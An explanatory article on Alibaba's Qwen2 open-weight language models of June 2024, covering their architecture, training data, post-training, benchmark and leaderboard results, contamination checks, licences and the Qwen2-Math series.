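# Qwen2: Alibaba's Open-Weight Language Models of June 2024

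## What did Alibaba release in June 2024, and how were the models built?

Qwen2 is a family of large language models that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released in June 2024. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Alibaba's Qwen team published the parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) of every Qwen2 model on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites for sharing models. The models are therefore open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them under the licence the maker sets. API Evangelist's *Hello Qwen2* (2024), a repost of the team's announcement, is dated 7 June, but the Qwen project page dates the release to 6 June.

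Qwen2 comes in five sizes, each with a base model and an instruct model. The base models are trained only to predict text. The instruct models, which have "Instruct" in their names, are base models trained further to answer requests. Four of the sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The fifth, Qwen2-57B-A14B, is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. It sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts, so it uses about 14 billion of its 57 billion parameters for each token. Alibaba kept its own licence for the 72B models and moved the rest to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The Qwen team later released vision and audio versions, which it had announced in the same post, and released a mathematics series in August.

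### Earlier Qwen models and the rivals of spring 2024

"Qwen" is short for Qianwen, Chinese for "thousands of prompts" (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Qwen Technical Report*). The Qwen team released its first open model, with 7 billion parameters, on 3 August 2023, followed by a 14-billion-parameter model in September and a 72-billion-parameter model on 30 November. The team trained the largest on 3 trillion tokens. Qwen1.5 came in February 2024 and brought the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to 32,768 tokens in every size. The team called it "the beta version of Qwen2" on its model card. The team's first MoE model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, appeared on 28 March, and the larger Qwen2 MoE model closely follows its layout.

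By then, several other companies had released large open-weight models. Meta had released Llama 3, dense models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats Llama 3 as the strongest open-weight series before Qwen2. The French company Mistral had released Mixtral 8x22B, an MoE model with 140 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active per token. DeepSeek-V2, an MoE model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had more parameters in total (236 billion) but fewer active per token (21 billion). In the Qwen team's own tests, Qwen2-72B beat Llama-3-70B on most benchmarks.

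### The five sizes

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Query heads / key-value heads | Context of the instruct model | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 24 | 14 / 2 | 32,768 | 12 trillion |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 28 | 12 / 2 | 32,768 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.6 billion | 28 | 28 / 4 | 131,072 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57.41 billion, about 14 billion active | 28 | 28 / 4 | 65,536 | 4.5 trillion, on top of Qwen2-7B's 7 trillion |
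| Qwen2-72B | 72.71 billion | 80 | 64 / 8 | 131,072 | 7 trillion |

The Qwen announcement gives two parameter counts for Qwen2-7B, 7.07 billion in its overview and 7.6 billion further down. Calculating the count from the layer dimensions that Yang and colleagues published gives 7.6 billion.

All five models are Transformers, the standard design for language models since 2017. Text passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. The models also share a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, carried over from the first Qwen. The table that turns these tokens into vectors takes up a large share of a small model's parameters, about 136 million of 494 million in Qwen2-0.5B. The two smallest models therefore use "tying", which means they reuse this table at the output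 instead of learning a second one.

Yang and colleagues intended the two small models for phones, earphones and smart glasses. They say the 7B model is widely used because, at 16 bits per parameter, it fits on an accelerator with 16 GB of memory.

### Grouped-query attention

The main change to the dense design concerns memory use. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the resulting weights to mix their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model generates text, so it keeps them in memory in a key-value cache, which grows with every token.

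In ordinary multi-head attention each query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA) lets a group of query heads share one set. Qwen2-72B has 64 query heads and only eight key-value heads, so eight queries share each set. The size of the cache per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Qwen2-72B, with heads of size 128 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, that gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. A text of 131,072 tokens then needs 40 GiB. If the model stored keys and values for all 64 heads, the same text would need 320 GiB, more than twice the space of the model's own weights. For Qwen2-7B the cache at that length is 7 GiB instead of 49.

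Qwen2 uses GQA in every model size, whereas Qwen1.5 used it only in the 32B and 110B models. Sharing keys and values makes a layer less flexible, but Yang and colleagues publish no comparison of equal-sized models with and without GQA, so how much it reduces quality, if at all, is unknown. It does save memory, because the model stores fewer keys and values, and without that saving the long contexts in the table would be of little practical use.

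### From 4,096 to 131,072 tokens

Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen2 models on sequences of 4,096 tokens for most of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Near the end of pre-training, they raised the length to 32,768 tokens and added many more long documents. They also changed how the models represent each token's position.

Qwen2 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, and that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The pairs turn at different speeds. In a head of size 128, pair *i* (counting from 0 to 63) turns by *b*^(−2*i*/128) radians per token, where *b* is the base frequency. The team raised *b* from 10,000 to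 1,000,000. The slowest pair therefore takes about 5 million tokens to make a full turn instead of about 54,000, so its angle can distinguish longer distances.

The team extended the context length from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens with two methods applied at inference. YARN adjusts the rotation speeds and rescales the attention weights so that a text longer than any in training still produces patterns like those the model was trained on. Dual Chunk Attention (DCA) splits the text into chunks and renumbers positions within and across them, which keeps the distances between tokens within the training range. If the text fits into one chunk, DCA gives exactly the same result as ordinary attention.

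Yang and colleagues tested the combination on two benchmarks. NeedleBench hides two to five facts in a long text and asks a question that requires putting them together. LV-Eval consists of 11 question-answering sets in which the evidence is scattered. Up to 32,000 tokens the two methods change nothing. Beyond that the differences are large:

| Test and text length | 7B-Instruct alone | 7B-Instruct with YARN and DCA | 72B-Instruct alone | 72B-Instruct with YARN and DCA |
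|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeedleBench, 128K | 38.77 | 66.32 | 73.05 | 90.27 |
| NeedleBench, 256K | 2.92 | 60.71 | 17.13 | 85.21 |
| LV-Eval, 64K | 28.03 | 42.14 | 42.92 | 53.03 |
| LV-Eval, 128K | 11.01 | 36.64 | 31.79 | 48.83 |
| LV-Eval, 256K | 0.55 | 34.72 | 2.88 | 42.35 |

At 256K tokens, twice the advertised limit, the models are nearly useless without the two context-extension methods but still work with them. Scores nevertheless fall as texts get longer. On LV-Eval, the 72B model scores 58.82 at 16K and loses ten points by 128K, even with both methods on. The 7B model falls from 87.07 on NeedleBench at 8K to 66.32 at 128K. It beats ChatGLM4-9B-1M, a Chinese rival with an advertised context of a million tokens, at every NeedleBench length, but falls slightly behind it on LV-Eval from 64K upwards. The LV-Eval scores can't be compared with those in other publications, because the team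 found the original scoring too strict and counted keywords instead.

The Qwen announcement relied on an easier test, Needle in a Haystack, in which a model must find a single fact in a long text. The 72B model was flawless up to 128K tokens, and the 7B model nearly so. The context lengths advertised for the instruct models, including 64K for the MoE model, come from this test, so they reflect the ability to retrieve facts. NeedleBench and LV-Eval are better guides to how well a model can reason over long texts.

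### Inside the mixture-of-experts model

A dense model sends every token through the same feed-forward network in each layer. Qwen2-57B-A14B replaces that network with 72 small ones, called experts. Eight are shared experts, which process every token, and the other 64 are routed experts, of which eight process any given token.

When the vector *x* for a token arrives, a small gating network *G* gives each routed expert a score. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The layer runs *x* through the eight experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

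*p* = softmax(*G*(*x*))

*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the eight experts with the largest *p*ᵢ

The shared experts are used for every token, without this selection. They can do the processing that every kind of text needs, which leaves the routed experts free to specialise.

The model's name comes from its parameter counts, which can be calculated from the published dimensions. Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 × 2,560 numbers, or about 27.5 million parameters. With 72 experts in each of 28 layers, the experts have 55.5 billion parameters in total. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, which together have 12.3 billion parameters. Attention and the vocabulary tables bring the total used per token to about 14 billion.

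Mixtral 8x7B, by contrast, has eight large experts per layer and picks two, which allows 28 combinations, while picking eight out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. Yang and colleagues argue that this variety makes the model more adaptable. The argument is reasonable, but they report no experiment comparing small experts with large ones.

The team built this model's experts from Qwen2-7B instead of training the model from scratch, using a variant of a technique called upcycling. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) describes the usual recipe, in which every expert starts as a full copy of the dense model's feed-forward network and the copies diverge because the router sends them different tokens. *Sparse Upcycling* also tested experts that started from random numbers, which took a long time to catch up when compared at equal compute.

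Qwen2's experts could not be full copies of the network they come from, because each expert has only 2,560 intermediate units and the network has 18,944. The procedure has four steps.

1. Copy the dense network ⌈*n* × *h*_E / *h*_FFN⌉ times, where *n* is the number of experts, *h*_E the width of an expert, *h*_FFN the width of the original, and the brackets mean rounding up. For the 64 routed experts this is 64 × 2,560 / 18,944 = 8.65, so nine copies.
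2. Shuffle the intermediate units within each copy. The order of the units makes no difference to what the whole network computes, but it decides which units end up in the same expert. Without shuffling, experts cut from the same place in two copies would be identical.
3. Cut the copies into experts and throw away what is left over.
4. Reset a randomly chosen half of each expert's parameters to fresh random values.

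After this the model trained on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

The last step is odd because it destroys half of what the dense model had learned in order to make the experts differ. Whether this helps probably depends on how much training follows. *SPRI* (2026) compared several ways of upcycling on translation from English into 15 languages. One of them, "noise upcycling", is similar to Qwen2's step but milder, adding random perturbations to some of the copied weights. It left the experts almost alike, with a measured diversity of 2%, and every earlier upcycling method in the comparison did worse than fine-tuning the dense model (training it further on the smaller, chosen set of data). But *SPRI* deals with upcycling when data are scarce, whereas Qwen2's 4.5 trillion tokens gave the model much more data from which to relearn what it had lost.

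The design makes the model faster. The documentation for PaddleNLP, a software library, reproduces Alibaba's model card and lists a test on two Nvidia A100 processors in which Qwen2-57B-A14B handled 9.40 requests per second and the dense Qwen1.5-32B handled 5.18. The design does not save memory, because all 57 billion parameters have to be loaded, which takes about 115 GB at 16 bits. Yang and colleagues aimed to match the quality of a dense model with 30 billion parameters and report that they largely succeeded. But on their in-house Chinese tests, the model scored lower than Qwen1.5-32B in knowledge (64.15 against 68.63), which they attribute to too little pre-training.

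### The training data

The team assembled a new corpus of 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2, up from 3 trillion for Qwen1.5. Yang and colleagues say mainly that it contains much more code, more mathematics, and text in about 30 languages. The Qwen announcement lists 27 languages besides English and Chinese, from German and Russian to Khmer, Cebuano and Urdu, and mentions work to reduce code-switching, in which a model slips into another language mid-answer. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the sources of the text or their proportions, so outsiders can't verify the description of the data, although they can check the architecture against the downloaded weights.

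The team used earlier Qwen models to help filter poor text out of the training corpus and to write some of the new text. It chose the mixture of sources by running experiments on scaled-down models. It also included instructions paired with answers, as it had for earlier generations, so even the Qwen2 base models had been trained on many requests before their instruction training began.

When the team loosened its quality filter, the corpus grew to 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on it was not significantly better than one trained on the 7-trillion-token set. Because the larger set also took more compute to train on, the team used the smaller one for the bigger models and trained only Qwen2-0.5B on all 12 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues suspect that more data does not necessarily help, but they don't report the comparison's scores or the size of the model they used.

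This seems to conflict with another passage, which credits the two smallest instruct models' gains over Qwen1.5 mainly to more pre-training data and calls data scaling an effective strategy. Both statements can be true if extra data helps only when it is good. But Qwen2 also changed the filtering, the data mixture and the later training, so the gains don't show how much the added quantity contributed.

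### From base model to instruct model

Post-training, the phase that turns a base model into an instruct model, uses far less data than pre-training, and the team tried to minimise human labour. The data consisted of demonstrations, which pair an instruction with a good answer, and preferences, which pair an instruction with a better and a worse answer.

The instructions came from large existing collections. A tagging program sorted them by topic and skill, people corrected the categories, and the team selected a varied and difficult subset. Qwen models then made the instructions harder by adding constraints. For each instruction, Qwen models of different sizes wrote several answers, and human annotators ranked the answers.

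Where the team could automate the judging, it did:

- In mathematics, a model wrote many solutions to a problem. Those that reached the correct result by a plausible route became demonstrations, and pairs of right and wrong solutions became preferences.
- In programming, a model wrote both the code and the tests, and running one against the other showed which solutions worked. The same trick served for instructions with checkable limits, such as a maximum length, for which the model wrote a small checking program.
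- For literary writing, which most annotators do badly, the team started from the answer. It took good works in the public domain and had a model write instructions to which they could be the reply.
- For safety and values, it drew up a set of principles and had models write answers that followed or broke them. Yang and colleagues do not print the principles, which would be of interest for the models' behaviour on Chinese political subjects.

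Training began with supervised fine-tuning: the model learned to reproduce the good answers in more than 500,000 examples, going through the whole set twice. Then came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works with pairs. Let *x* be the instruction, *y*⁺ the better answer and *y*⁻ the worse one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives to it. DPO minimises

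−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. At the start the two models agree, the square bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the model makes the better answer more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the worse one. Older methods of learning from human preferences, such as the PPO algorithm that the Qwen team had used alongside DPO for Qwen1.5, need a separate reward model, a model trained to score answers, to steer every update. DPO learns from the pairs directly.

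The team applied DPO in two stages. In the offline stage, the pairs came from the finished preference collection. Such a collection holds answers from other models or earlier versions, whose mistakes may differ from the current model's. So in the online stage, the current model wrote several answers to each instruction, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the next pair for DPO. Preference training tends to weaken some of a model's other abilities, and Yang and colleagues used their own technique, the Online Merging Optimizer, to limit this loss.

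The recipe did not work equally well at every size. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored about the same as Llama-3-70B-Instruct (77.6 against 77.3), but Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored only 54.7 against 72.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the 7B model "greatly falls behind" on this test and planned to improve it with better post-training data.

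## Did Qwen2-72B-Instruct deserve first place on the leaderboards?

Qwen2 took first place on two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of open-weight models. Alibaba announced the earlier first place on 11 June 2024, days after Qwen2's release. At the end of that month, Hugging Face replaced all the tests, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct led Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct by more than six points. The second result is much better documented, and Qwen2 still leads after the obvious corrections. But its clearest advantage was in mathematics, and Llama 3 matched or beat it on several other measures.

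### The old leaderboard

Alibaba (2024) reported that Qwen2 led the open models, but didn't give a score or say which Qwen2 model it meant. Qwen2's entries disappeared from the leaderboard that same month. In *What happened with qwen2 ratings?*, the user NovNovikov complained that ratings visible the day before were gone. A member of the leaderboard team replied that the parser, the program that assembled the table, seemed to have removed them, and that Llama 2 70B had the same problem. The team later pointed users to the new leaderboard.

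By then Hugging Face no longer trusted the old tests, and *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained why. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues), ARC (school science) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Some newer models also showed signs of contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in a model's training data. This affected GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) because some fine-tuning sets included them. MMLU also contained wrong answers, and a formatting rule in GSM8K penalised wordy models.

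These faults make Qwen2's first place on the old leaderboard weak evidence of its ability. Yang and colleagues found that the Qwen2-72B base model led Llama-3-70B by 9.2 points on TruthfulQA, 6.5 on GSM8K and 4.7 on MMLU, while the two were within half a point of each other on ARC and HellaSwag. Most of Qwen2's advantage was therefore on tests that Hugging Face considered contaminated or faulty, though this doesn't show that Qwen2 had trained on them.

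### Six new tests and a new way of scoring

The new leaderboard opened with six tests. An automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, posted Qwen2-72B-Instruct's results in *Adding Evaluation Results*:

| Test | What the model has to do | Normalised score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow explicit instructions, such as including a keyword | 79.89 | 80% |
| BBH | Solve varied problems in logic, arithmetic and language | 57.48 | varies by task |
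| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of school competitions | 35.12 | 35% |
| GPQA | Answer science questions written by experts with PhD-level knowledge | 16.33 | 37% |
| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and similar puzzles of about 1,000 words | 17.17 | varies by task |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a harder, corrected version of MMLU with up to ten choices | 48.92 | 54% |

The old leaderboard used raw scores, as its team confirmed to Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. The new one used normalised scores, on which random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

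normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

MMLU-Pro questions have ten choices, so guessing gets 10% right. On the normalised scale, where 0 means chance level, Qwen2's 48.92 means it answered 10 + 0.9 × 48.92 = 54% of the questions correctly. BBH and MuSR contain tasks with different numbers of choices, so Hugging Face's team said in *Raw results to normalized results* to work out the chance level for each task separately.

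Normalising scores can change a ranking. Hugging Face gave the example of two models that take one test with written answers and another with two choices per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40. Model A has the higher raw average, 26 against 25, but its 52 is barely above the 50 expected from guessing. After normalisation, which counts scores below chance as 0, A averages 2 and B averages 5.

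The normalization formula assumes that every MMLU-Pro question has ten choices. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic objected that some have only three to nine. The team agreed that this was true of about 17% of the questions, but kept the formula for consistency. Because the formula is the same for every model, it can't change their order on that test.

Qwen2-72B-Instruct ranked first with a published average of 43.02, ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 36.67. Its six scores in the table average 42.49, but the difference doesn't change the order. Hugging Face had started with a hand-picked group of important models and expected the order to change as more models arrived.

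### Why Alibaba's MMLU-Pro score was ten points higher

Yang and colleagues report 64.4% on MMLU-Pro for the same model that got 54% on the leaderboard. Neither they nor Hugging Face explains the gap. A likely cause is whether the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, which usually improves scores on such questions. Hugging Face says it used five worked examples and measured plain accuracy over ten choices. Yang and colleagues used five examples for the base model, which scored 55.6%, but they don't describe their prompts for the instruct model, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the method.

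Scores from the two sources therefore shouldn't be mixed. Comparing Qwen2 with Llama 3 is safer within a single source, and the leaderboard has the advantage that neither company ran the tests.

### Correcting for Llama's science score

Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a normalised score of 4.92 on GPQA, which looked wrong because its base model had 19.67. A score of 4.92 means the instruct model answered about 29% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge.

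Other measurements make that unlikely. Yang and colleagues report 41.9% on GPQA for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 42.4% for Qwen2. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B*, a page in the research institute's model database, lists 41% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the same test, and Qwen2-72B also has 41% there. The way the leaderboard asked the questions probably put Llama's instruct model at a disadvantage.

If Llama had kept its base model's GPQA score, it would have gained 14.75 points on one of the six tests, raising its average by about 2.5 points to 39.1, still almost four points behind Qwen2.

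### How much of the lead came from mathematics

Hugging Face credited Qwen2's lead mainly to mathematics, reasoning over long texts and knowledge. The mathematics test was later found to have a grading fault that had lowered Qwen models' scores. The grading program looked for a fixed closing sentence and tried to extract the answer from it, so it marked a correct answer wrong if the model had introduced it in other words. It also had trouble with intervals, matrices and percentages.

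Staff discovered the fault when they noticed that Qwen models scored much lower than Alibaba's own results suggested. A user, ChuckMcSneed, had raised the same problem with a next-generation model in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, and the team had replied that mathematically correct answers didn't count if they were in the wrong format. In February 2025 the team re-scored all 3,751 models submitted to the new leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the average model gained 4.66 points on the 1,324 problems, and the scores of Qwen models more than doubled.

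That is an average over several generations, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct may have gained much less. Epoch AI's *Qwen2-72B* lists 39% on MATH Level 5, four points above the leaderboard's original 35%. Llama 3-70B has 23% in the same database. Epoch AI's results support the lead in mathematics without depending on Hugging Face's grading program or on Alibaba.

Qwen2 would still have led with a score of zero in mathematics, though. That would have lowered its average by 5.9 points, slightly less than its margin of 6.35. Llama would have been clearly ahead only if the GPQA correction had also been applied.

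Alibaba's own mathematics scores are less stable. It reported a score of 59.7 for Qwen2-72B-Instruct on the full MATH test in its June announcement, and 69.0 in its July technical report. The GSM8K score rose from 91.1 to 93.2. The model's other scores that appear in both are identical, and so are Llama's, so the revision doubled Qwen2's lead over Llama on MATH from 9.3 points to 18.6. In a note dated 16 July, the Qwen team said that the report takes precedence where the two differ, but did not explain the change. A nine-point difference for a model with the same name suggests that the test settings matter a great deal.

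### Where Llama 3 was as good or better

Yang and colleagues also compared the instruct models on private tests that the Qwen team had built itself. The table sets some of the public tests beside them:

| Test | Qwen2-72B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.3 | 82.0 | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.0 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 62.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 80.2 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
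| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.7 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 17.3 |
| MATH | 69.0 | 50.4 | 52.9 | 30.0 |
| Private English tests: knowledge | 83.00 | 83.06 | 73.75 | 71.01 |
| Private English tests: comprehension | 73.58 | 76.31 | 63.09 | 64.71 |
| Private English tests: coding | 53.03 | 57.18 | 36.41 | 42.56 |
| Private English tests: mathematics | 82.15 | 79.70 | 75.67 | 65.82 |
| Private English tests: average | 72.94 | 74.06 | 62.23 | 61.03 |

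The private results deserve attention because Alibaba had no reason to make its own model look worse. They confirm the lead in mathematics but reverse the one in programming. The contrast is sharpest among the small models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat its Llama rival by almost 18 points on HumanEval but lost to it by six on the private coding tests. This may be because Qwen2 had seen more material resembling HumanEval. But it also won on LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from recent programming contests to make contamination less likely, so the private tests may instead have required different skills. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger model's deficit in English to the amount of English text in pre-training and to the quantity and variety of its later training data.

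Qwen2-72B-Instruct also ranked below Llama-3-70B-Instruct in June 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. This is surprising because Yang and colleagues reported a higher score for Qwen2 than for Llama (86.7 against 84.0) on MixEval, an automatic test whose results they describe as close to the Arena's.

The Arena also has weaknesses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best result, and that closed models appeared in more comparisons than open ones. The second bias does not obviously favor one open-weight model over another. Unlike the leaderboard, the Arena measures which answers people like, and a model can be better at competition mathematics without giving more appealing answers to everyday questions.

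Epoch AI's later index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rates Qwen2-72B and Llama 3-70B almost equally, at 122 and 121. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 also scores 122. Among the indexed models available at its release, including closed ones, Qwen2-72B ranked sixth. It now ranks 187th of 248, two places above Llama 3-70B, and the best model scores 173.

Alibaba's own comparisons with closed models also support ranking Qwen2 first only among open models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, averaged 76.11 on the private English tests, three points above Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Qwen2 was slightly ahead on the private Chinese tests, 69.58 to 68.87. When professional annotators graded answers in ten other languages from 1 to 5, Qwen2 averaged 3.93, GPT-4o 4.09 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 4.15. Each language had only one annotator, so small differences mean little.

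### Had Qwen2 seen the test questions?

All of the public scores would be less reliable if Qwen2 had learned the test questions in training. The Qwen team tried to prevent this by removing training texts that resembled them. Matching short runs of words caught too many harmless texts, because unrelated texts often share common formulas and lines of code. So the team added a condition based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, even with other tokens in between. It removed a training text if this series had at least 13 tokens and covered at least 60% of the shorter text.

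Yang and colleagues then checked the remaining training data with a stricter rule, which flags a test question if any run of 13 tokens in it also occurs in that data. If a 100-token question shares only a 20-token formula with a longer training text, the stricter rule flags the question, but the earlier filter would have kept the text because 20 tokens is well below 60% of the question.

They compared the instruct models' scores on the full tests with those on the unflagged questions alone:

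| Test | Questions flagged | 72B, full test | 72B, unflagged only | 7B, full test | 7B, unflagged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 75.0% | 86.0 | 87.0 | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| MultiPL-E | 37.7% | 69.2 | 69.2 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| MATH | 31.7% | 69.0 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| MBPP | 29.6% | 80.2 | 79.7 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.6% | 64.4 | 65.6 | 44.1 | 46.5 |
| MMLU | 11.2% | 82.3 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
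| GPQA | 1.0% | 42.4 | 41.8 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| IFEval | 0.9% | 77.6 | 77.4 | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 93.2 | 92.8 | 85.7 | 85.6 |

Yang and colleagues argue that most matches are false positives, caused by code and equations too common to give any real help. They publish no examples or count of these, so their argument depends on comparing scores with and without the flagged questions. If the models had memorised those questions, removing them should lower the scores, but no score falls by more than one point, and several rise.

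The comparison makes large-scale memorisation less likely, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. On MATH, the published figures imply that the 72B model solved about 57% of the flagged problems and 75% of the others. The flagged problems may be harder, in which case some memorisation could have raised the score on them and still left it below the score on the others. Separating difficulty from memorisation would require testing a model that had never seen either group of problems. On HumanEval, only 41 of the 164 problems remain after the flagged ones are removed. Each is worth 2.4 points, so the 72B model's one-point change isn't meaningful. Flagging problems by shared wording also misses paraphrased and translated questions.

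On the new leaderboard, the risk of contamination varies by test. GPQA and IFEval have almost no flagged questions, MMLU-Pro has some, and MATH has many. The analysis doesn't cover BBH or MuSR. Contamination could therefore have inflated part of Qwen2's lead, but nothing in the table suggests that it produced the whole lead.

The team used a similar filter for Qwen2-Math, the mathematics series of August 2024. Qwen reports that it removed exact copies first and then texts with long overlaps. It checked the pre-training data against tests including GSM8K and MATH, and the data for later training against others as well, among them OlympiadBench and the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition. The announcement doesn't include a table like the one above, so readers can't judge how much overlap was left.

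### The end of the leaderboard

Models that other developers had built on Qwen2 had overtaken the original by 14 March 2025, when a Hugging Face user, burtenshaw, announced that the Open LLM Leaderboard had been retired. Burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena and several specialised rankings in its place, and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One developer objected that the remaining rankings mostly covered the big providers' models, leaving independent developers nowhere to compare their own. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

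## What was built on Qwen2, and why did developers choose it?

Developers turned Qwen2 into uncensored chatbots, models that process images and a mathematics series. Altered versions of the 72B model rose to the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Few developers explained why they had picked Qwen2, but their choices suggest that its quality at 7 and 72 billion parameters mattered most. Software support also helped. At launch, Qwen listed more than a dozen existing tools for fine-tuning, compressing and running its models. The licences helped mainly at the smaller sizes.

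### What the two licences allow

Alibaba released the smaller sizes under Apache 2.0, hoping to speed up their commercial use. The 72B models kept the Tongyi Qianwen agreement, which Alibaba had written for the first Qwen models in August 2023. The split caused some confusion. In *Licence?*, migtissera had read on Twitter that a model was under Apache 2.0 but found Alibaba's own licence on its page. A member of the Qwen team explained that the 72B models were the exception.

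Qwen published the full agreement with an earlier model, Qwen1.5-110B, and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, distributes Qwen2-72B with the agreement of the same date. The two licences differ as follows:

| | Apache 2.0 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B) | Tongyi Qianwen agreement (72B) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Free at any scale | Free, but a product with more than 100 million monthly active users needs Alibaba's permission |
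| Changing and sharing the model | Allowed if the developer passes on the licence, marks changed files and keeps the notices | Allowed on similar conditions |
| Using the model or its output to improve another language model | No restriction | Forbidden, except for Qwen models and models derived from them |
| Suing over the model | A patent claim against the model ends the developer's patent rights under the licence | Any claim that the model or its output infringes the developer's rights ends the whole licence |
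| Withdrawal | Irrevocable for developers who keep to the terms | Alibaba may end it after a breach, and the developer must then delete the model |
| Disputes | No law or court specified | Chinese law, courts in Hangzhou |

Very few companies have a product with 100 million monthly users, but training one model on another's answers is common, so the ban on using Qwen2-72B to improve other models affects many more developers. They may fine-tune the model and sell the result, but may not use its answers to train a Llama model. With Qwen2-7B, they may do both. Developers own their changes to the 72B model and can add their own terms, but they must pass the agreement on, so its limits also apply to derived models.

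### How Alibaba built Qwen2-Math

The best-documented model family built on Qwen2 is Alibaba's Qwen2-Math, released on 8 August 2024 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. According to *Open Models for Math and Audio*, the largest version's licence has the same limit of 100 million monthly users as Qwen2-72B's. Alibaba can set new terms for each model it makes, so Qwen2-Math-7B may not have the same Apache licence as Qwen2-7B.

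According to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the team made the series by taking copies of the Qwen2 base models saved partway through pre-training and training them further on about 700 billion tokens of mathematical text. To find this text on the web, they trained a small classifier to recognise mathematical pages, then used the pages it found to improve the classifier and locate more. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct scored the quality of the collected text. Qwen2-72B-Instruct extracted and cleaned up problems from the best material and wrote new problems with answers. Under the 72B licence, an outside developer could use the same method only for a model derived from Qwen.

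The team next trained a reward model to score solutions. It collected 206,000 problems in English and had an unfinished version of Qwen2-Math write six answers to each. A program labelled each answer right or wrong by its final result, and the team dropped problems where the six answers were all right or all wrong. The team built the reward model from a fine-tuned model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, *r*.

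If *k* of the six answers to a problem *x* are right, there are *k*(6 − *k*) ways to pair a right answer *y*⁺ with a wrong answer *y*⁻. The training minimises the average loss over these pairs:

−1 / (*k*(6 − *k*)) × Σ log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) )

where σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. With two right answers and four wrong ones there are eight pairs. A reward model that gives all six answers the same score has a loss of 0.69. If it scores both right answers two points above all the wrong ones, the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores one right answer a point above the wrong ones and the other a point below them, the loss is 0.81, worse than with no preference at all. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a problem with nine pairs from counting for more than a problem with five.

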